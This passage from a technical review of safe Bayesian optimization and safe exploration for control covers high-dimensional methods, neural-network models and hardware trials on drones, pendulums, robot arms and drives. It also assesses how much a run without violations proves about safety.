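A Lyapunov check needs no trials once the model is accurate enough, but on a uniform grid it is just as sensitive to dimension. The finest check in the earlier one-dimensional example used a spacing of 0.0025, or 801 points between −1 and 1. The same spacing requires about 640,000 points for two state variables and 410 billion for four. A wider spacing increases the margin Lτ, and the check may then fail everywhere.

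The verifiers described earlier have handled systems with ten state variables, but only when the dynamics were known. If a GP has to learn the dynamics, it first needs enough data to make its error small throughout those ten dimensions, and faster verification doesn't reduce how much data it needs.

### Searching without a grid

A particle swarm replaces the grid with a set of candidate points that move through the continuous space towards promising regions. The program can still require the chosen point's lower confidence bound to be above the safety threshold, so a swarm that searches poorly wastes trials but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. However, Bottero and colleagues note that the swarm version of SafeOpt has no exploration guarantee, because the swarm may miss an expander that an exhaustive search would find.

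Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022) say in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* that the swarm also needs extra adjustments to work well. They use pattern search instead, which tries points around the current one, doubles its step after an improvement and halves it otherwise. On a simulated motor drive with three controller gains, their fastest good run took 17 seconds and reached a cost of 3.4, while SafeOpt with its finest grid took 56 seconds and reached 4.3. The search for expanders considers a certified and an uncertified point together, so it has six variables instead of three. They left the effect on SafeOpt's guarantees to future work.

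LoS-GP-UCB, by Fiedler and colleagues, builds on LoSBO, whose certified set is a union of balls around the tested points. Inside each ball, the algorithm looks for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound by following the slope from several starting points. These searches are independent, so they can run in parallel. LoSBO's safety proof still applies and does not depend on the GP, but no theorem shows that the algorithm will explore every setting it can safely reach.

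On functions of one variable, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with a sound β. Fiedler's team then ran it on standard test functions in 2, 6 and 10 dimensions, using 100 repetitions of 100 trials each. They compared it only with random search on these functions, which is a weak baseline in high dimensions. The chance that a random step points within 60 degrees of the goal falls from about 33% in two dimensions to about 6% in ten.

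As in the LoSBO experiments, the Lipschitz constant L came from a fine grid. The ten-dimensional function was also favourable, because it depends only on the distance from the centre and so its steepest slope is about 1.7 in any number of dimensions.

### Searching along lines

Kirschner and colleagues reduce the problem to one dimension at a time. Their algorithm, SafeLineBO, draws a line through the best point found so far, runs SafeOpt on that line, and then draws another line through the new best point. Each line can have the same number of candidate points, such as 50, whether the machine has two settings or forty. Every trial has the same safety guarantee as in SafeOpt, under the same assumptions.

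A search restricted to lines still needs more exploration as the number of dimensions grows. With random directions and no safety constraint, the bound on the remaining error, apart from the error left on each line, shrinks like K^(−2/(d−1)), where K is the number of lines and d is the number of dimensions. Halving it takes about 6 times as many lines in six dimensions and 23 times as many in ten. If the function varies in only some directions, d counts only those, and the user doesn't need to know how many there are. The bound is much better near a well-shaped optimum, where doubling the number of dimensions multiplies the required number of trials by about eight with the squared-exponential kernel.

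The shape of the safe region also matters. Suppose it looks like a U, with the search starting in the left arm and the optimum at the top of the right arm. A straight line between them crosses unsafe ground, and the safe route passes through worse settings at the bottom. SafeOpt can take that route, whereas SafeLineBO keeps returning to the best point it has found.

Kirschner's team compared the method with SafeOpt on a two-dimensional function and with SafeOpt's swarm version in 6 and 10 dimensions. Over 100 repetitions, the line methods came closer to the optimum, although the result depended strongly on the starting point. The team also used the method on a particle accelerator with up to 40 settings. *BOIDS* (2024) argues that the unconstrained version is no longer competitive with recent high-dimensional methods, and suggests that random directions and the restriction to a line are the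 reasons.

### Assuming that the settings act separately

If the safety function is a sum of six functions, each depending on one gain, the user can learn six curves instead of one six-dimensional surface. A kernel that is a sum of one-dimensional kernels expresses this assumption. If each curve took 10 tests, about 60 tests could be enough, whereas a grid with 10 values per gain has a million points.

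An additive model may certify an unsafe setting with great confidence if the gains interact. Suppose the safety value is 0.6, and raising either of two gains lowers it to 0.4. The model predicts 0.2 when both are raised. If the interaction lowers the value by another 0.3, the true value is −0.1, which is unsafe.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) allows for interactions by also including products of two or more one-dimensional kernels. For a motor controller with six gains, the paper includes every product up to the product of all six kernels, which is the ordinary squared-exponential kernel. Adding other kernels to that one can only increase the information gain, so the full sum loses the theoretical advantage. The paper's proof uses the growth rate for separate effects and doesn't cover the kernel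 used on the motor.

The bound on the number of trials also has the number of dimensions d as an exponent, growing like (β√d/ε)^d. With six gains to tune, halving the error ε multiplies the bound by at least 64. The theorem defines the reachable region as whatever the algorithm has certified once the uncertainty at the region's edge is small. It therefore limits how long expansion can take, but doesn't show how large the region will be when expansion stops.

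The method did well in simulations, where Wang's team ran 100 searches on each of three functions, with 150 trials in two dimensions and 200 in six and ten. None of the safe methods, including the swarm versions of SafeOpt and StageOpt, tested an unsafe point. An additive method without safety constraints tested unsafe points in 7% of trials in two dimensions, 19% in six and 63% in ten. The additive and swarm methods used kernel parameters chosen by hand for these functions, while the line methods used default values, so the speed comparison is uneven.

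Hand-chosen kernel parameters that produced no violations on known functions were evidently less reliable on the real motor. In five runs of 100 trials each, the new method broke a limit 39 times, the swarm version of SafeOpt 39 times and the swarm version of StageOpt 61 times. Most of the new method's violations were of a soft performance limit, and it never broke the limit on the control signal. The line methods had between one and five violations, but they were subject only to the performance limit.

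### Staying close to the best point

Wei and colleagues reached far higher dimensions by weakening the safety requirement. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, first compresses the settings into fewer dimensions, then searches a box around the best safe point. The box grows after repeated successes and shrinks after repeated failures, including unsafe trials. If the compression preserves distances, the GP's predictions carry over to the original settings. A learned compression preserves them only approximately, and the team warns that its errors can lead to unsafe trials.

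HdSafeBO accepts a point z if μ(z) + βσ(z) ≥ 0, so it uses the upper confidence limit where SafeOpt uses the lower one. Assuming the function is a draw from the GP, each trial is safe with probability at least α if Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For α = 0.9, β must be at most −1.28, which makes μ(z) + βσ(z) a lower limit. With a positive β, the guaranteed probability of safety is below one half.

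On 100 random problems with 1,000 settings, where the functions depended on only 40 combinations of those settings, 81% of the points in HdSafeBO's runs were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for the other methods. Each run had 500 points, including 200 initial ones, so about 95 were unsafe. HdSafeBO also found the best scores. On the simulated arm, compression reduced the 3,575 weights to 325, and HdSafeBO again outperformed the other methods. In a later trial with a paraplegic patient, three of 504 stimulation settings were unsafe and none of the three caused pain or injury, but clinical knowledge had already narrowed the choice of settings.

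| Method | Most dimensions in simulation | Trials per run | Unsafe trials | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm versions of SafeOpt and StageOpt | 10 | 200 | None in 100 runs | No exploration guarantee |
| SafeLineBO | 10 | 200 | None in 100 runs | May not get around bends in the safe region |
| Additive kernels | 10 | 200 | None in 100 runs | Errors if gains interact in ways the kernel leaves out |
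| LoS-GP-UCB | 10 | 100 | Impossible if L and the noise limit are valid | No exploration guarantee |
| HdSafeBO | 3,575 | 500 in the 1,000-dimensional test | 19% in that test | Safety only with a chosen probability per trial |

### Starting from a simulator

A simulator can replace the engineer's model in the earlier methods, so that the GP only has to learn the simulator's error. This error may be much simpler than the machine, although the number of dimensions stays the same. In SBSRL, the norm bound B then applies only to the error.

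The number of sampled functions that SBSRL's theorem requires grows at least as fast as exp(nB²/2), where n is the number of state variables. With n = 12 and δ = 0.05, B = 3 requires more than 8 × 10²³ functions, while B = 1 requires about 1,200. The true numbers are larger because these figures leave out the requirement that one sample closely match the real dynamics. A user who chooses the smaller B still has to justify it for states where nobody has compared the simulator with the machine.

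### Neural networks in place of GPs

Exact GP calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, and ordinary kernels are poorly suited to camera images. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers. Learning systems for such inputs often train a group of neural networks, called an ensemble, to predict the same thing, and use the networks' disagreement as the margin of error. Others use a latent model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how that list will change.

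The safety proofs for GPs can often be restated for models such as ensembles, provided the real dynamics always lie within the model's stated margin. This condition, called calibration, follows from a kernel and a norm bound for a GP, but it must be assumed for an ensemble. The ensemble's safety guarantee therefore holds only if that assumption is true.

Using a larger β to widen the margin may not help. Suppose five networks were trained only on safe states and all predict a safety value of 0.3 for a new state where the true value is −0.1. Their disagreement is zero, so the margin is zero for any β. By contrast, the predictive uncertainty of a GP with an ordinary kernel grows again far from its data. Testing the ensemble on held-out data can't rule out this error, because those data also come from states that were safe to visit. A latent model may also compress a safe and an unsafe scene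 to the same numbers, in which case no margin on the predictions can separate them.

The guarantee in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes a well-calibrated model. *ActSafe* also proposes a separate practical version for control from images. Benchmark tests measure that version's performance, but they do not establish that its networks are calibrated.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) add a conservative policy that the user already trusts. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores optimistically and switches to this policy when a pessimistic forecast requires it. SOOPER plans in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the conservative policy takes over. They prove that SOOPER is safe throughout learning and bound its total shortfall in reward. The switch still depends on the forecast, so an overconfident model could trigger it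 too late.

The largest recent cases have different kinds of support:

| Case | Size | Status of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026) | Drone with 10 state variables | Proved for the equations entered, without learning the dynamics |
| Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) | Epidemic model with 10 state variables | Proved for the equations entered, without learning the dynamics |
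| ActSafe (published in 2025) | Camera images | Conditional for the theoretical algorithm, empirical for images |
| SOOPER (2026) | Standard benchmarks and real hardware | Conditional on the model and the conservative policy |
| SBSRL with GPs (2026) | Simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Conditional in theory, empirical for the version tested |
| SBSRL with a network ensemble (2026) | Real model car with 45 input numbers | Empirical |

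The car's 45 numbers include a window of five past measurements, so its physical state has far fewer dimensions. In three runs, the ensemble version kept the cost within its limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. If each run counts as one test, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence.

One can also use the network only to propose experiments, as LoSBO does with its GP, and check their safety with a separate rule that has its own assumptions.

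## Trials on robots and other physical systems

On a real machine, unlike in a simulation, researchers do not know the true function and so cannot count every mistake. Factors that the model leaves out, such as wear or a change of load, can also cause failures. Hardware trials therefore test whether the usual kernels and constants are good enough in practice, although most of these trials are short.

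### How common the methods are

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune a controller directly on hardware. Of these, 57 used plain Bayesian optimization and 16 used safe exploration. Those 16 studies tuned controllers for six laboratory demonstrators, five industrial systems, two walking robots, a gripper, a racing car and a hockey-playing robot. None of the review's 17 medical studies used safe exploration, although a bad trial in one could hurt someone.

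The true number is higher because the review does not aim to cover every venue. Its count leaves out GoSafeOpt on a robot arm, StageOpt with a spinal patient, and a car-steering study that the review itself describes as an application of LoSBO.

The plain method can be a reasonable choice. It assumes that the engineer can name a range of settings that are all acceptable to try, which is often realistic because most of the studies tune fewer than ten settings. In many laboratories, a failed trial also wastes little more than the time it takes to restart.

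Most teams that use safe exploration set β to 2 or 3, so the safety theorems don't cover their results. Many also fix the kernel's parameters before the first trial, most often choosing a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and a short length scale.

### Four trials side by side

Besides the trials already described on Berkenkamp's drone, the GoSafe pendulum and the GoSafeOpt robot arm, there is a fourth well-documented trial. In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) tuned a rotary drive of a kind common in semiconductor machines. No team reported a violation in its main runs.

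| System | Settings and seed | Safety limit on | Kernel | Search range in length scales | β | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2, from (−0.4, −0.4) | Flight score | Matérn | 14 | 2 | 30 |
| Pendulum | 2, from one of two safe regions | Angles of arm and pole | Matérn | 100 | 3 or 1.73 | More than 120 per run |
| Robot arm | 3, from (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Distance from a wall | Squared-exponential | 12 | 3 | 3 runs of 50 |
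| Rotary drive | 3, from (15, 0.05, 3) | Vibration and position error | Squared-exponential | 1.5 to 3 | 2 or 3 | Up to 250 in the first test |

The fifth column shows how much these searches differ even with the same β. The drive's kernel assumes that the safety functions change only gently over the whole range, so a few tests can certify large steps. The pendulum's kernel lets them change roughly 30 to 70 times faster, relative to the range, so the search must take tiny steps.

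### The drone and its crash

In the first flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues counted a setting as safe if it did not score much worse than the starting controller. Their printed formula requires a cost of at most 95% of the starting controller's. The starting controller would fail this test, so they presumably meant to set the limit slightly above its cost. The best setting they found moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target.

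The same team later switched to a different controller with two settings, a time constant and a damping ratio. At first they again judged safety only by a performance score, this time based on the drone's distance from its target position. The search moved towards very short time constants, which make the drone react quickly but also amplify measurement errors. The drone crashed badly, and the team stopped the experiment.

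The dangerous settings scored well, so a wider confidence band would not have corrected this mistake. The team needed a better measure of danger, so they added a second safety function that limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, since a drone that is becoming unstable swings rapidly around its target. The search then stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous settings. The limit left only a small margin, because the manoeuvre itself requires about 0.4 radians per second.

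They then had the drone fly in a circle with a radius of one metre. The GP took flight speed as an additional input, so results at 1 metre per second helped certify settings at higher speeds. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking a limit, and any higher speed would have violated the limit on tracking error. The best settings were less aggressive at the higher speed, so keeping those from the slow flights would have been risky. Choosing each experiment took an ordinary laptop well under a second.

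### The pendulum and the robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. GoSafe tuned two controller gains under the constraint that neither the arm nor the pole turn more than 90 degrees. The pole never dropped over several runs. GoSafe also found a second region of safe gains, whose best controller slightly outperformed the best one in the first.

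For comparison, the team ran a method that discourages risky settings but does not forbid them. It found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, far fewer than GoSafe needed, but it had 10 failures in the first run and 7 in the second. A user might accept those failures on this sturdy pendulum, but the team points out that they would have severely damaged a more fragile robot.

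GoSafe's lack of failures depended heavily on its backup controllers. When it searched outside the first safe region, it interrupted most trials because the pendulum came too close to the edge of the region the backups covered. This result is good evidence that the backups worked, but it doesn't show that the GP could predict which new controllers were safe.

Two details make the pendulum results harder to interpret. The paper sets β to 3 but elsewhere uses √β as the number of standard deviations, so the confidence band extended either 3 or 1.73 standard deviations on each side of the mean. If the GP is right, a setting that only just passes has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe with the wider band and a 4% chance with the narrower one. The comparison with SafeOpt is also based on the 20 trials of GoSafe's first stage. Even if each trial had certified everything within one length scale, 20 trials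 would have covered less than 1% of the search range, so SafeOpt might have found a better controller in the first region with more time.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm that had to follow a path without touching a wall. They tuned three gains as multiples of the manufacturer's values, between 0 and 1.2. In three runs of 50 trials each, neither GoSafeOpt nor the swarm version of SafeOpt violated the safety limit, and GoSafeOpt found better gains. In at least one trial, the arm headed for the wall until GoSafeOpt switched to a backup controller.

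The best controller followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's. Two of its three gains were 1.2, the highest value the team allowed, so better settings may lie outside the search range.

Sukhija and colleagues report that they used a simulator to find a plausible range for the kernel parameters and β, then fixed β and adjusted the kernel parameters in what they call controlled safe experiments on the arm. The 150 trials don't include these experiments. Someone with a new machine and no simulator would have less help choosing the constants, so the results from the arm may not carry over.

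In a simulated task where the arm had to reach a target, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe on average. That is about four unsafe trials across 20 runs of 200 trials each, even though β was 4. All of these failures occurred in the stage that works like ordinary SafeOpt. The team notes that a larger β could prevent them but would slow the search.

### A drive whose load changes

König and colleagues adapted GoOSE to keep a drive well tuned as its working conditions changed. Their version certifies settings from the confidence band alone, and its GP takes a number describing the current conditions as an extra input. They write that a constant β of 3 is enough in practice and cite the drone flights among their evidence, although those flights used a β of 2. The review by Stenger and colleagues lists a β of 2 for the drive study itself.

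In the first hardware test, the team changed another part of the controller every 50 trials. The search did not finish within the first 50 trials, but it needed only 16 under the last set of conditions because the GP could reuse data from earlier trials. In the second test, the team wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase friction and later removed them. After the bands were added, the tracking error returned to nearly its earlier level within ten trials. The drive stayed within both limits throughout.

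They then repeated the first test without giving the GP any information about the changes. Some settings that had been safe under earlier conditions now broke a limit, mostly the limit on position error. The effect was worse in simulation, where the team doubled the load, which allowed more aggressive settings without dangerous vibration, and then restored the original load. The search continued to treat the aggressive settings as safe and violated both limits several times.

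The GP failed here because it received conflicting results for the same setting and had no input that could explain them. A user therefore has to know in advance which conditions affect safety and be able to measure them. The method also assumes that the seed set contains a safe setting for every condition. König's team could meet these requirements because they caused the changes themselves, but factory operators may not notice a worn bearing until the vibrations have increased.

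### Trials that broke their limits

Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and co-authors that reports safety violations on an autonomous racing car because the kernel parameters were wrong. The case is important because the setup was typical. Much like the drone team, the racing team used a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, a short length scale, fixed parameters and β = 2. A length scale is short only relative to how quickly the real function changes, and a car close to the limit of its grip can lose control after a small change.

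According to the review, this kind of problem is one reason many later teams fix the kernel parameters instead of refitting them during the search. Fixing them prevents the failure described earlier, in which two similar readings make the model far too confident, but it doesn't help if the fixed values are wrong, as they were on the racing car. Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to choose the values for a truly unknown function.

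The motor trials with additive kernels, described in the previous section, give the clearest failure rates on hardware. The additive method and the swarm version of SafeOpt each broke a limit in 7.8% of trials, and the swarm version of StageOpt in 12.2%. Most of the additive method's violations were less serious than a crash, but each one still meant that a safety certificate was wrong.

A larger β or a shorter length scale might have prevented some of the violations on the motor and the racing car, but neither would have corrected the drone's incomplete safety measure or the missing input in the drive's model. Before adjusting the confidence band, a user should therefore consider what could damage the machine without lowering the measured safety value, and what could change between two trials of the same setting.

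### From walking robots to room heating

The methods have also been useful in other trials, for which the published reviews give few numbers. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that Widmer and co-authors tuned both the gait and the feedback settings of a real walking robot in 2023. Like the drone and drive teams, they let the certified set depend on the current operating conditions, and they fixed the kernel parameters in advance. Walking is a demanding test of the smoothness assumption because a small change in the gait can make the robot stumble.

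Kirschner and colleagues tuned up to 40 settings on a particle accelerator, a free-electron laser. Their study is one of the few exceptions to the review's finding that nearly all hardware studies tune fewer than ten. In 2019, Fiducioso and co-authors tuned the controller of a room's heating. Because the best settings can depend on the outdoor temperature, they also used a model that takes such conditions into account. Heating is a low-risk application, since a bad trial is more likely to make people uncomfortable than to break anything.

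Menn and co-authors applied LoSBO to car steering in 2024. In their review, Stenger and colleagues credit this work with reducing the time and expertise needed to adapt a steering controller to a new vehicle. LoSBO needs a valid Lipschitz constant, which they suggest estimating with a simulation or a sensitivity analysis. Carmakers usually have good simulators, so LoSBO suits car steering better than it suits a machine that nobody has modelled.

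More recent trials have moved towards industrial machines and systems that change over time. In 2024, Holzapfel and co-authors tuned the position controller of a drone whose dynamics changed during the search. Their program adapts when it detects a change, so it does not need a model of how the drone will change. In 2025, König and co-authors tested safe exploration combined with a model of gradual change on high-precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry. The same year, Puigjaner and co-authors used safe exploration on miniature racing cars.

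In 2026, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* reported 20 safe trials on a real pendulum, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reported three runs on a model car. Wendl and colleagues also ran SOOPER on real hardware. These trials show that the newer methods can run on physical machines, but there are too few trials to tell whether the methods fail less often than SafeOpt.

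### Keeping a moving machine in safe states

Nearly all of these trials used methods that certify settings. Methods that certify states have been tested much less on hardware, and most of those tests used reachability analysis. In the drone flights of Akametalu and colleagues, the drone hit the ground twice without a check on the model's errors and did not hit it when the check was used.

Fisac and colleagues let a drone improve its own flight controller by reinforcement learning. A safe controller took over only when the drone reached the edge of the computed safe set or when measurements gave reason to doubt the model. The drone learned a suitable controller without crashing and retreated from a strong disturbance that the team introduced during the flight, even though the safety analysis treated the drone as a point mass.

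The Lyapunov methods that enlarge a region of attraction have been tested almost entirely in simulation. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their two methods, one for fixed controllers and one for changing controllers, on simulated pendulums, and Richards and colleagues did the same with their Lyapunov neural network. The planning methods SafeMPC and SageMPC, and the bandit method of Capone and colleagues, have also been demonstrated only in simulation.

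Lyapunov exploration has requirements that are hard to meet on a real machine, such as an exactly known resting point and a way to reach any state the algorithm selects for measurement. With SafeOpt, the user only has to enter new settings, run the machine and record a score. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and it means the published evidence for Lyapunov exploration is more about the calculations than about physical machines.

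### How much a run without violations proves

If each trial independently has probability p of being unsafe, the chance of 30 safe trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, 30 safe trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10% per trial.

| Safe trials in a row | Example | Highest failure rate per trial still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pendulum, 2026 | 13.9% |
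| 30 | First drone flights | 9.5% |
| 150 | Robot arm | 2.0% |
| 564 | Spinal stimulation with StageOpt | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | None of these trials | 0.1% |

The motor trials had a failure rate of 7.8%, so such rates do occur in practice. At that rate, a team would still have about a 9% chance of completing 30 trials without a violation, so the drone's record alone cannot rule out that its search was as unreliable as the motor's.

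These figures are also too optimistic, because trials in the same run are not independent. They all use the same kernel, so if its length scale is wrong, every certificate in the run is affected. The risk also varies during a run, because a test at the edge of the certified set is more dangerous than repeating a setting that has already worked. Once König's search had met its stopping rule, the drive kept using the best setting. Counting such repetitions as new trials makes the record look stronger than it is.

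The table therefore applies at best to more trials on the same machine, with the same seed and constants. Only independent runs can support a claim about other machines, and most hardware studies have only a few. Teams are probably also less likely to publish a search that broke their robot, which would make published searches look safer than typical ones.

Laboratories have other protections. An operator can switch off the motors, a tether can catch a falling robot, and an emergency stop can cut the power. Stenger and colleagues describe experiments that end early because an operator or an automatic safety function intervenes. If a team counts only damage, it can record such a trial as safe even though the algorithm chose a dangerous setting.

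A hardware report is much more useful if it gives the number of interventions as well as violations, and the number of earlier trials the team used to choose the constants. On the pendulum, for example, there would be many interventions and no violations. A user whose machine can't be stopped during a trial would need to know both counts.
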